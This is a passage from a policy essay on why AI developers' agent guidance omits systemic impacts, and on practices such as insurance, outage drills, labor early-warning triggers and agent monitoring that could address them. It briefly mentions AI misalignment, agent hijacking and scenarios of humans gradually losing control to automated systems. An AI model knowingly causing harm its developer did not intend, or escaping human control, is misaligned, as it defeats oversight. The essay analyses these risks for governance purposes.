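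A method that starts from a failure misses harms that occur without one. If every firm's agents work well and clerks still cannot find jobs, there is no malfunction to trace to a careless party. Shavit left systemic problems to the end of his talk, where he said they "don't have to do with any one actor's actions". His example was many people using the same agent, which then fails in the same way for all of them. He explained that the practices were about what each individual party had to think about.

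He did raise wider problems. Early in the talk he quoted a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which police forces, government offices and armies become so automated that their leaders keep formal authority but lose control. He also stressed that one company cannot make agents safe alone, because many parties have to follow good practices. But he then turned to each party's duties and did not return to Christiano's scenario.

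A duty does not have to depend on fault, however. One car's exhaust makes no noticeable difference to a city's air, so someone with asthma could not hold a particular driver responsible. Governments can still require every car to pass an emissions test, and an inspector can check whether it has. Every lender could likewise have a duty to keep staff who can take over from its agents, even if nobody could show that any one lender would cause a shared failure. After an outage, an investigator could check which lenders had kept these staff, just as Shavit and colleagues wanted investigators to do after a direct harm.

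Experts also seem to think that someone is responsible for these risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the specialists saw the group's anonymous answers and could revise their own. They considered 24 risks, including competitive pressure and unemployment, and assigned high or primary responsibility for nearly all of them to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

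These ratings combined whether a party ought to act, whether it can, and whether it contributes to the harm. A developer might score highly on unemployment because it builds the technology, even if it could do little for someone who has lost a job. Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility and none acts on it.

Reid and colleagues describe conditions that could produce such a sink among agents from different organizations. When no single party governs the systems these agents share and common standards are voluntary, safeguards exist only where someone volunteers to build them, and they will never cover every agent.

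The lack of a party at fault is therefore a good explanation for the missing practices in 2023. It does not explain well why later guidance left the subject out, because a company can warn readers about a problem without knowing whom to blame, as OpenAI had already done.

### What a developer can change

A developer might also leave out a subject because the developer can do little about it. Google DeepMind researchers gave this reason in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025). The paper sets out how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It lists four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend), mistakes, and structural risks.

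Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, define structural risks much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did in 2019, as harms that no change to a single person's behavior or a single AI system would have prevented. They write that these risks are "much harder for an AI developer to address" because they often require new norms or institutions. Each risk may also need its own approach, and deciding what counts as a solution may be a political question. For these reasons, the paper leaves structural risks out of its scope.

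*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, is vaguer. It lists structural risks among the four areas and says that the paper has "a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment", but it does not say that the paper sets structural risks aside, or why.

Shah and colleagues call these risks serious even though they exclude them. They also exclude mistakes, but for nearly the opposite reason, because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe mistakes unlikely. The paper covers only harms that would significantly damage humanity, so it would have left out smaller harms, such as the loss of a few thousand clerical jobs, in any case.

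How much a developer can do about a problem depends partly on how it describes the problem, as the paper's treatment of attack and defense shows. Shah and colleagues list an upset balance between attackers and defenders as a structural risk, because AI could make it easier to attack someone and deny it. In their discussion of misuse, however, they propose using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, so that criminals with access to a dangerous model can do less damage, which would affect the same balance. A company has no obvious place to start if it asks how society can keep attack and defense in balance, but it can test its own model, restrict access and help defenders prepare if it asks what a criminal could do with that model.

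A developer could approach some correlated failures in the same way. If 10,000 firms run agents on one model, its developer could release an update to 100 of them first, so that a fault would stop agents only at those firms. Shah and colleagues already recommend deploying systems in stages to limit mistakes. Labor displacement is harder to turn into a question about one model, because the same model can help a clerk in one firm and replace one in another.

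Saeri and colleagues partly agree with Google DeepMind. They argue that risks from market structure and the distribution of wealth belong to competition policy and labor protection, not to developers' safety teams. But their experts thought the risk from competitive pressure could be reduced. They estimated about a 17% chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed, and a 7% chance if governments and organizations made pragmatic efforts. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For inequality and unemployment, the chance was still 11% with such efforts. These estimates are rough, and the panel may have been more worried than most experts, since some members had nominated themselves.

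Limited control is a fair reason for a developer's safety researchers to concentrate on other risks. It is a less convincing reason to leave systemic impacts out of agent guidance, because most readers of that guidance are not model developers. A company that deploys agents decides whether to keep hiring beginners and whether to depend on a single supplier. A guide could cover these decisions even though the model developer doesn't control them.

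### Too little evidence to write a practice

There was a good case in 2023 for waiting to set practices on indirect impacts. Shavit said that his team had not made "align the model" one of its practices, partly because the field was changing too quickly to set reasonable standards. He thought best practices "should not surprise anybody". Practices for indirect impacts could not have met this standard when agents were still of little practical use. When an audience member asked about agents belonging to different parties, Shavit replied that the paper had not gone far into the subject and called for more research.

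Whether even a simple precaution is worth its cost can depend on numbers that nobody has. For example, spare staff might cost a lender $2,000 a day and prevent a $500,000 loss on any day when all its agents failed. The lender would spend $200,000 for each loss prevented if such days came once in 100 days, which is worthwhile, but $2 million if they came once in 1,000 days, which is not. It cannot easily tell which rate is right, because it could well go two months without such a day in either case.

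But Shavit and colleagues wrote practices for direct harms despite not knowing all the details. They advised deployers to test agents, though they could not say how much testing was enough, and they listed dozens of other questions they could not answer. They could also have advised firms to keep some spare staff and left the number as an open question.

OpenAI did pay for research on the paper's open questions. Shavit said in his talk that the company had allocated "a whole bunch of large grants", which suggests the program made awards even though none appear in the nonprofit's tax filing. He didn't name the recipients or say whether any were studying indirect impacts.

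Other research soon followed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which appeared 14 months after the white paper, is a report on dangers that involve several AI systems, and it leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one system. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues were proposing controls for agents that work across organizations, economists had studied payroll records, and computer scientists had measured how often different models make the same mistakes. If a lack of evidence had been the main obstacle, agent guidance should have covered indirect impacts in more depth as the evidence improved.

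That is what happened with hijacking, which was missing from the 2023 practices but now appears in all five companies' guidance. However, hijacking is easier to study than indirect impacts because a security team can attack an agent, add a defense and attack it again. Nobody can test a policy on junior hiring that quickly. Research on indirect impacts has so far produced more evidence of possible harm than of remedies that work. Even Saeri and colleagues, who asked experts which risks were worst and who should act, did not ask which measures would be effective.

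### What customers reward

Customers also care about hijacking, unlike indirect impacts. A firm does not want an agent that forwards its email to a criminal, so preventing this helps a supplier sell its agents.

Shavit made a similar point when someone asked how to get companies to adopt safety practices. He compared the practices with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. How well a developer runs those tests does not affect which product users choose, so he thought the state had to require them. But an agent without good safeguards is usually worse to use, so customers will complain and the company may lose business. He imagined "a Yelp for agents" that would reward careful companies.

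A review site would do little about indirect impacts, because the people harmed are often not the customers. If 20 employers use recruitment agents that all reject the same capable applicant, each employer can still fill its vacancy and leave a good review, but the applicant has no product to review. In this respect, indirect impacts are more like the dangerous capabilities that Shavit thought the state would have to deal with.

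Some advice on indirect impacts would also cost a supplier money. If a customer who spends $1 million a year on one company's agents splits the work equally between two suppliers as a precaution, the company loses $500,000 a year. Advice to adopt agents more slowly could delay the whole $1 million. By contrast, advice on approving purchases helps the company keep the customer.

Research on a related subject offers evidence that such incentives affect what developers publish. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined how AI developers and outsiders report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the detail of each evaluation from 0, for nothing, to 3, for enough information to understand the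 result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outsiders.

The method probably explains part of this gap. The researchers found many of the outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so those studies were unlikely to score 0, while a developer's report got a 0 for every subject it left out.

The interviews are more informative about motives. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 10 people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies that do not want to look bad leave it out.

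Reuel and colleagues also distinguish subjects that are difficult to report on from subjects that developers have chosen to neglect. They put privacy and the working conditions of content moderators mainly in the first group, because reliable methods are lacking, and environmental costs in the second. Developers clearly knew how to report environmental costs, because they did so fairly consistently in earlier years, but they reported them much less after the third quarter of 2023. OpenAI's agent guidance looks more like the environmental case, since the company had already described all four indirect impacts in 2023.

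This is only an analogy. Reuel and colleagues excluded society-wide effects, such as inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. Their "labor" category, which only 8% of the release reports mentioned, covers people who prepare data and moderate content, not workers displaced by AI. Commercial motives cannot account for all the low scores. Release reports from nonprofit developers averaged 0.56, the same as those from companies. One interviewee suggested that nonprofits evaluate less because they have fewer resources.

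Universities also neglect some of the same subjects as companies. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published since 2020 by five leading companies and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for high-stakes uses and risks of deployed AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These areas came up in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The search terms did not directly cover any of the four indirect impacts, and a keyword search will have missed some relevant papers.

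Universities have no agents to sell, so if the explanation were purely commercial, we would expect a much larger difference. Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of existential-risk thinking, which they say treats the model itself as the source of danger. This only partly fits Google DeepMind's exclusion of structural risks. Shah and colleagues concentrate on catastrophic harm, but the risks they set aside include a gradual loss of human control, which could itself be catastrophic.

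A shortage of data may matter more. Companies hold detailed records of how people use their systems, and academics see very little of them. The university share could therefore be low partly because companies choose to keep these records private, possibly for commercial reasons.

### Who wrote the documents, and for whom?

Shavit said he had done all his work on the white paper in OpenAI's policy research team, which he compared to a think tank within a larger organization. The team studied how society should handle increasingly capable AI, not just what individual companies should do. By the time of his talk, he had moved to a policy planning team in the company's global affairs department.

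Some of his co-authors left OpenAI. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported the departure of Miles Brundage, who had helped write both the white paper and the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers. Brundage said that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led and moving its staff to other teams. Its economic research group was reassigned rather than closed. Steven Adler, who also helped write the white paper, had left by January 2025, when *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported his view that AI laboratories were taking a "very risky gamble".

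OpenAI published its practical guide to building agents later in 2025. This order of events is consistent with the company losing interest in indirect impacts when these people left, but does not prove it. A product team might have written the same guide even if those people had stayed. OpenAI's staff changes also do not explain why Google and Anthropic left the impacts out of their guidance.

A later dispute is more relevant to labor displacement. In December 2025, WIRED reported claims by four unnamed people that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's potential harm to the economy. The excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* adds that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing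 Research*, the economist Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, and defended the team's work as rigorous analysis of how AI is affecting the economy. According to an internal message quoted in part in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the company should still talk about hard subjects, but because it puts AI into the world itself, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes and "build the solutions".

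OpenAI's later publications fit that message fairly well. Four months after the WIRED report, it proposed a public wealth fund and wage insurance, and it then paid outsiders to examine its ideas, so it had not stopped discussing job losses. It may have become more willing to publish remedies than evidence of harm, but that claim relies on anonymous sources, whose complaint was about economic research rather than agent guidance.

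The type of document probably matters more than the changes in staff. Shavit and colleagues wanted to inform regulators and courts as well as builders, whereas OpenAI's 2025 guide is for teams building their first agent. These teams want to know which tools to connect and when to involve a human, so a chapter on the labor market would seem out of place.

If coverage depends on readership, documents for a broad audience should discuss indirect impacts more often than technical manuals do, whichever company publishes them. The documents roughly fit this pattern. IBM's paper on opportunities and risks, which came from its AI Ethics Board, mentioned job losses. Google's paper on securing agents covered none of the four impacts, but Google DeepMind's long study of the ethics of AI assistants discussed runaway failures and the economy in detail.

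There are exceptions. Anthropic's agent principles address the wider industry and policymakers and call for cooperation between companies, but they leave out all four impacts. Microsoft's list of failure modes is a technical document, but it describes how an organization can lose its expertise and become dependent on one supplier.

The change in guidance may also look larger than it was, because the white paper was an exceptional starting point and most of the later documents came from other companies. OpenAI is the only one of the five companies that clearly moved from discussing all four impacts to discussing none.

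### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about which impacts developers would cover and where.

| Explanation | Adoption races | Labor displacement | Offense-defense balance | Correlated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No party at fault | Warnings without practices | Warnings without practices | Duties for whoever releases a dangerous model | Duties for developers of widely used models |
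| Limited control | Appeals to governments | Appeals to governments | Tests and limits on access | Precautions by developers of widely used models |
| Too little evidence | Very little | More as studies appear | More as tests improve | More as studies appear |
| Customer demand | Silence | Silence in guides for customers | Security products | Silence about relying on one supplier |
| Type of document | Policy papers | Policy papers | Security policies | Research papers |
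| **What developers published** | Almost nothing | Data and proposals, nearly all outside agent guidance | Tests and access programs, outside agent guidance | Research, and a few warnings in agent guidance |

Limited control best explains how developers have handled the offense-defense balance. They can test their own models and choose who gets them first, and they have done both. Customer demand gave them another reason to act, because a model with fewer restrictions on security work is useful to defenders and companies can sell it.

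A simple commercial explanation doesn't fit labor displacement well, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both drawn public attention to possible job losses. But most of their proposals are for government action and would not discourage businesses from buying agents in the short term. OpenAI's guide for those businesses doesn't discuss job losses. Commercial motives therefore seem more likely to affect where developers discuss the subject than whether they discuss it.

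Developers have published less about correlated failures than one would expect, since the developer of a widely used model is easy to identify and hold accountable, and can limit some shared faults. Customers may not have asked for such precautions because no large shared failure of agents has yet hurt them. A developer would also lose sales by recommending a second supplier, although Microsoft, which sells AI, has warned about dependence on one vendor.

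The lack of guidance on adoption races is the hardest to explain. Governments could act on these races just as they could on job losses, but developers have published almost no policy papers asking them to. A lack of evidence may be part of the reason, though AI providers have customer data that could help supply it. Customer demand is the explanation that fits best, because the obvious advice to a company in a race is to adopt agents more slowly. But developers may also doubt that such races are common, since nobody has yet shown that firms vet their agents less because of their rivals. Published documents are not enough to determine which of these reasons mattered more.

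## What practices could be recommended, and who would carry them out?

Each of the four impacts has at least one workable practice to address it, but a model developer could fully carry out few of these practices alone. Researchers have focused most on ways to monitor large numbers of agents and to trace an agent to someone accountable for it. Payment companies and regulators have begun to try some of these ideas, but there is little evidence yet on how much harm they prevent.

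### Seeing what many agents do

A regulator cannot respond to a shared failure without knowing where agents are in use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out. All three resemble practices in the 2023 paper.

These records are most useful for indirect impacts when someone combines them. One agent that moves money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but a huge number doing so at once could overload a bank's servers. A monitor could therefore send an alert when the agents' collective activity passes a threshold, for example when prices set by many agents begin to move together. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that such information can help regulators judge whether their policies work.

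A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) described the shared systems that agents might need. It compared them to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer in ways that driver training cannot. Its examples included certificates that show which safeguards an agent has, channels for reporting incidents, and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. A company can benefit from rollbacks even if nobody else uses them, but an agent's identifier is useless until other parties recognize it.

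Identification has advanced furthest, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), while systems for detecting and remedying harm are less mature. Reid and colleagues give the example of Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. When an agent buys something, the merchant and the banks involved can tell that the cardholder did not make the purchase personally.

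*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tested a way to trace an agent without a universal register. An investigator puts distinctive content (a canary) where a suspicious agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent then searches for the canary. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and more elaborate ones withstood attempts to remove them. The method requires the supplier's cooperation, so it would probably not help with an agent that a criminal runs on a private computer.

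Counting agents can also mislead. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. Without reliable identifiers, a monitor could mistake a few people running many agents for many separate users. Reid and colleagues note that website owners can get free certificates from Let's Encrypt, but no widely trusted organization issues credentials for agents.

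### Insurance against skipped vetting

A firm racing to adopt AI agents needs a reason to vet them even if its rivals don't. An insurer could provide one by charging careless firms higher premiums, much like the charge in the two-firm game.

Suppose a standard requires independent review of every risky change an agent makes to a live system. An insurer measures the share of these changes that a firm releases without review, and raises the premium if that share exceeds 5% in a quarter. Without review, the firm has a one-in-20 chance each year of losing $2 million, an expected loss of $100,000. Review cuts the chance to one in 100 and the expected loss to $20,000. The insurer can therefore charge a firm that skips review $80,000 a year more. If review costs $50,000 a year, the firm saves $30,000 a year by doing it.

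The insurer also knows more about rare failures than the firm does, because with 1,000 careless customers it would see about 50 losses a year. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that records of how often human overseers reject an agent's actions could help insurers too.

This could fail in several ways. If vetting costs $120,000, the firm will pay the higher premium instead. It may also go without insurance unless the law or its customers require it. The premium reflects only losses the firm would have to pay for, so it does little for outsiders who cannot claim. And if all 1,000 customers use a model with the same flaw, the insurer could face $2 billion in claims at once, so it might refuse to cover the failures that matter most.

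Singapore has begun to build the testing part of such a system. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) introduced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026) reports that the government's starter kit for firms checks which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what decisions it makes.

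Singapore's financial regulator has worked with banks and financial technology firms on a framework that checks and records an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. Firms have tested it in payments, wealth management and compliance, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Xinhua does not report how many mistakes the checks caught. Learning whether shared tests slow an adoption race would also require comparing how carefully competitors vetted their agents before and after the tests were introduced.

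### Early warning for labor agencies

US law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. This gives workers and labor agencies some time to prepare. It does not help people whom firms never hire, and the payroll data suggest that AI has mainly affected this group.

Each quarter, a labor agency could compare how many people aged 22 to 25 start work in occupations exposed to AI and in other occupations. AI providers would report how much people use agents for each kind of work. If hiring in exposed occupations fell 10% behind for two quarters in a row while agent use there rose, the agency would begin paying employers to hire beginners.

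The response could be expensive. Suppose employers in a region used to hire 2,000 beginners a quarter for these jobs and now hire 1,800. If the agency offers $5,000 for each beginner hired and hiring recovers to 1,900, it spends $9.5 million on 100 extra jobs, or $95,000 each, because it also pays for 1,800 people employers would have hired anyway. Paying only for hires above each firm's recent average would cost much less, although some of the money would go to firms that were growing regardless.

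The trigger could also give false alarms, since a rise in interest rates might cut hiring just as agents were spreading. A practical obstacle in the United States is that most states' payroll tax records do not include occupations, so employers would have to add them.

Researchers who design controls for agents have mostly left this problem to others. Chan and colleagues excluded widespread unemployment from their 2025 paper to keep its scope manageable. Reid and colleagues also excluded "diffuse societal impacts". They explain that companies give little weight to harms such as the loss of dignified work when assessing their own risks, so market forces do little to prevent them.

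Under this plan, an elected government would choose the trigger and the response, and AI developers would supply data that nobody else has. The objection that developers have no legitimate authority to set labor policy would therefore not apply. Developers could still influence policy by deciding how to classify use, so the agency should define the categories and have the right to check the figures.

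### A head start with an end date

Some developers already give vetted defenders early or less restricted access to models. They could make this more useful by deciding in advance what defenders have to achieve before everyone else gets the model.

The developer would first use the model to look for serious flaws in widely used software and report them to the software's makers. It would then track how many important users had installed the fixes. It might release the model once 85% had done so, or after 90 days at the latest, so that the slowest organizations couldn't delay the release forever.

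Suppose there are 10,000 hospitals, of which 60% install the fixes within 30 days and 85% within 60. A release on day 30 leaves 4,000 hospitals exposed, and a release on day 60 leaves 1,500. If the extra month costs the developer $100 million in sales, protecting each of the additional 2,500 hospitals costs $40,000. That could be much less than the cost of a successful attack, but the developer would be paying for a benefit that goes to the hospitals.

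The plan also fails if a rival releases an equally capable model on day 10. Developers could agree on common terms for early access, but some rivals will be in other countries. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, thinks countries can find common ground on evaluation, incident reporting and communication, and so prevent reckless competition (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Small clinics would need help installing fixes, because many have nobody to do it quickly. A government could pay for that help even without any agreement among developers.

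### Practicing for a shared outage

A company can check which of its own agents run on the same model and replace some of them, but it cannot see how many other companies depend on that model. Reid and colleagues describe this shared reliance as "unobservable to any deployer" once agents operate in open environments, so an industry body or regulator would have to collect the information.

A financial regulator, for example, could have each large bank list the model and cloud service behind every important agent. If more than 30% of the country's payments came to depend on one model, each bank would have to switch off its agents for one day twice a year and measure what share of urgent payments its staff completed. A bank that completed less than 90% would have to train more people or arrange a better backup.

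Training 40 employees for two days a year at $400 a day would cost a bank $32,000, and service would be slower during the drills. A bank might cheat by bringing in extra staff on the day, so some drills should be unannounced. The regulator would also need to count how many banks plan to use each backup supplier. If 50 banks all plan to switch to a supplier that can take only five, 45 of them have no backup.

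European banks already do something similar for technology in general. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they must keep a register of their technology suppliers, consider whether they depend too heavily on any of them, and test their own resilience. Supervisors could extend this work to the models behind agents.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) advises organizations that deploy agents on some systemic and indirect impacts. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added systemic and multi-agent risks in May, and more detail on how the loss of employees' working skills can disrupt a business. The framework recommends training that preserves basic skills. It also suggests tracking how often human reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond, which could reveal whether they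 are approving everything.

Nagaraj and Lee give a reason not to leave such precautions to each firm. Suppose an attacker must spend $1 million to find a way to hijack a model and can then steal $10,000 from every firm that uses it. The attack would bring in $500,000 if 50 firms used the model, less than it cost, but $10 million if 1,000 did. Each new customer makes the model a better target but does not compensate the others for the added risk. In their mathematical model, firms therefore spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall is larger when trouble at one firm can spread further.

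Companies also need to tell each other about failures. Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that a company may keep quiet about a failure to protect its reputation, and pointed to aviation, where confidential reports let the industry learn from mistakes. Such reports would mostly help firms avoid future failures. When a failure is already spreading, someone may have to halt agents on many platforms at once. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan for this, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the interruption it caused by halting agents.

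*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends testing agents together, as Microsoft's researchers later did in their simulated market. It also calls for work on who should be liable when no single system caused the harm, and suggests learning from financial markets, where regulators have long dealt with automated traders.

### What counts as systemic in EU law?

Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk is one tied to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, because of either a model's reach or harm to, for example, public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", as quoted by the consultancy Emergo by UL.

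The main duties of providers of these models are to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. CSET, the Georgetown center that held the 2024 workshop on agents, explains that providers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, and the duties apply whether or not a provider signs it. The code's safety and security chapter covers model providers, not companies that only deploy agents.

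The risks covered by the code include cyber offence and chemical weapons, according to the EU's Joint Research Centre. The European Commission's examples, quoted by the security association ASIS, also include loss of control over a model. A provider can look for most of these dangers by testing one model, so much of the four impacts falls outside the code.

| Impact | Does it fall under the EU's definition? | Reason |
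|---|---|---|
| Adoption races | Mostly not | The danger comes from how deployers compete, and the duties fall on model providers |
| Labor displacement | Arguably | Large job losses could harm society as a whole, but it would be hard to tie them to one advanced model |
| Offense-defense balance | Partly | Providers must deal with cyber offence, but not with how well defenders keep up |
| Correlated failures | Partly | A failure of one model could count, but not a weakness spread across ordinary models |

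Of the four duties, reporting is the most useful for correlated failures. According to the law firm BCLP, a provider has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines help regulators learn about disasters, but if every lender's chatbot failed and recovered on the same day, the disruption might not count as irreversible, even though it would be a valuable warning.

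Singapore relies more on guidance. In October 2026, its government said that existing guidelines applied to agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

### Can competitors agree on safety?

Several of these practices require competitors to cooperate, and antitrust law restricts what they can agree on. If every large bank agreed to wait a year before using agents, customers might miss out on cheaper services, and regulators would have good reason to object. An agreement on how to test agents is much safer legally, because a bank whose agent passes can start using it the same day.

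Companies can use even a technical standard to exclude rivals. American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, once packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that this was not immune from antitrust law. Large AI companies could similarly write a test that only they could afford. To reduce this risk, a standards group could admit small firms and customers, publish the reasons for its decisions, and keep prices and launch dates out of its discussions. Governments could also set the rules themselves, so that competitors would not need to agree on them.

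Firms may hesitate to join even a lawful agreement if they fear being the only ones to keep it. One solution is an assurance contract, in which each firm's promise takes effect only when enough others have signed. Similarly, some crowdfunding sites charge backers only if a project reaches its target. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that agents could make such commitments for their owners. In an adoption race, the contract would also need a penalty for cheating, since a firm could gain by skipping vetting after its rivals had signed.

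### Monitoring without a central file on everyone

Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that monitoring could threaten privacy and centralize control. The concern is greater for agents that handle much of a person's life, because a record of the agent's actions is close to a record of the person's. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments or deployers could abuse the power that monitoring gives them. An agent's actions may be easier to watch than a person's, since many of the agent's actions pass through one company. Toner and colleagues also expected that measures to make agents more visible would conflict with privacy and security.

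However, many of the practices above require much less than a full record. A labor agency needs to know how much bookkeeping agents do in a region, and a bank regulator needs to know which model a payment system uses. Neither needs to know whose books the agents keep or to see the payments. Real-time monitoring can also work without stored logs, just as a filter can block an abusive message without keeping a copy.

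When investigators need names, Chan and colleagues suggest giving them only the relevant records, after the investigators show a compelling need or a third party approves. Chan and colleagues cite the US regulator of commodity trading, which collects identifying information on traders whose volume passes a threshold. A similar threshold could exempt people who use one or two agents for errands.

These limits reduce the danger but do not remove it, because a later government could loosen them. They also leave gaps, since people can run open-weight models on their own computers without a deployer watching. Cloud companies might notice very large private deployments from the computing power they use. Monitoring every small one would intrude on many people, and determined criminals would probably still escape detection.

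### Would voluntary advice change anything?

Most existing advice on agents is voluntary, so companies can ignore it when that benefits them. In 2025, Chan and colleagues doubted that AI companies would always give users enough control over agents, because some controls could reduce profits. They compared this to social media companies, which could let people limit the sensational content they see but would lose advertising revenue.

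Voluntary advice can gain force over time. Toner and colleagues discuss how courts might use industry standards to decide whether someone was negligent. If most lenders kept trained staff ready to take over from their agents, a lender that kept none would have a harder time defending that choice after an outage. Insurers and large customers can also write a standard into their contracts. Secure websites became the norm in a similar way, partly because certificates were free and browsers flagged sites without them.

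This works better for some impacts than for others. A customer may refuse to deal with an agent that lacks a certificate, but is unlikely to ask whether the agent's owner still hires junior clerks, so advice alone will probably do least for displaced workers.

### Who could start?

| Impact | A developer alone | Industry agreement | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption races | Make review of risky changes the default | Shared vetting tests and insurance terms | Require testing or insurance where failures would hurt outsiders |
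| Labor displacement | Publish how people use agents in each occupation | A common format for usage data | Track hiring, set the trigger and pay for the response |
| Offense-defense balance | Give defenders early access and count installed fixes | Common terms for ending the head start | Help small organizations install fixes and coordinate with other countries |
| Correlated failures | Release updates in stages and report outages to customers | Confidential incident reports and shared identifiers | Map dependence on each model, require drills and authorize emergency halts |

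A developer could add several of these measures to its agent guidance on its own. It could advise customers to find out which of their agents share a model, practice working without agents, and keep some junior positions. Customers would decide whether to follow the advice, so it would not raise legitimacy or antitrust questions.

The industry agreements are urgent, even though few of the companies Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Shared identifiers and reporting channels will be much easier to build now than after thousands of companies have settled on incompatible ones.
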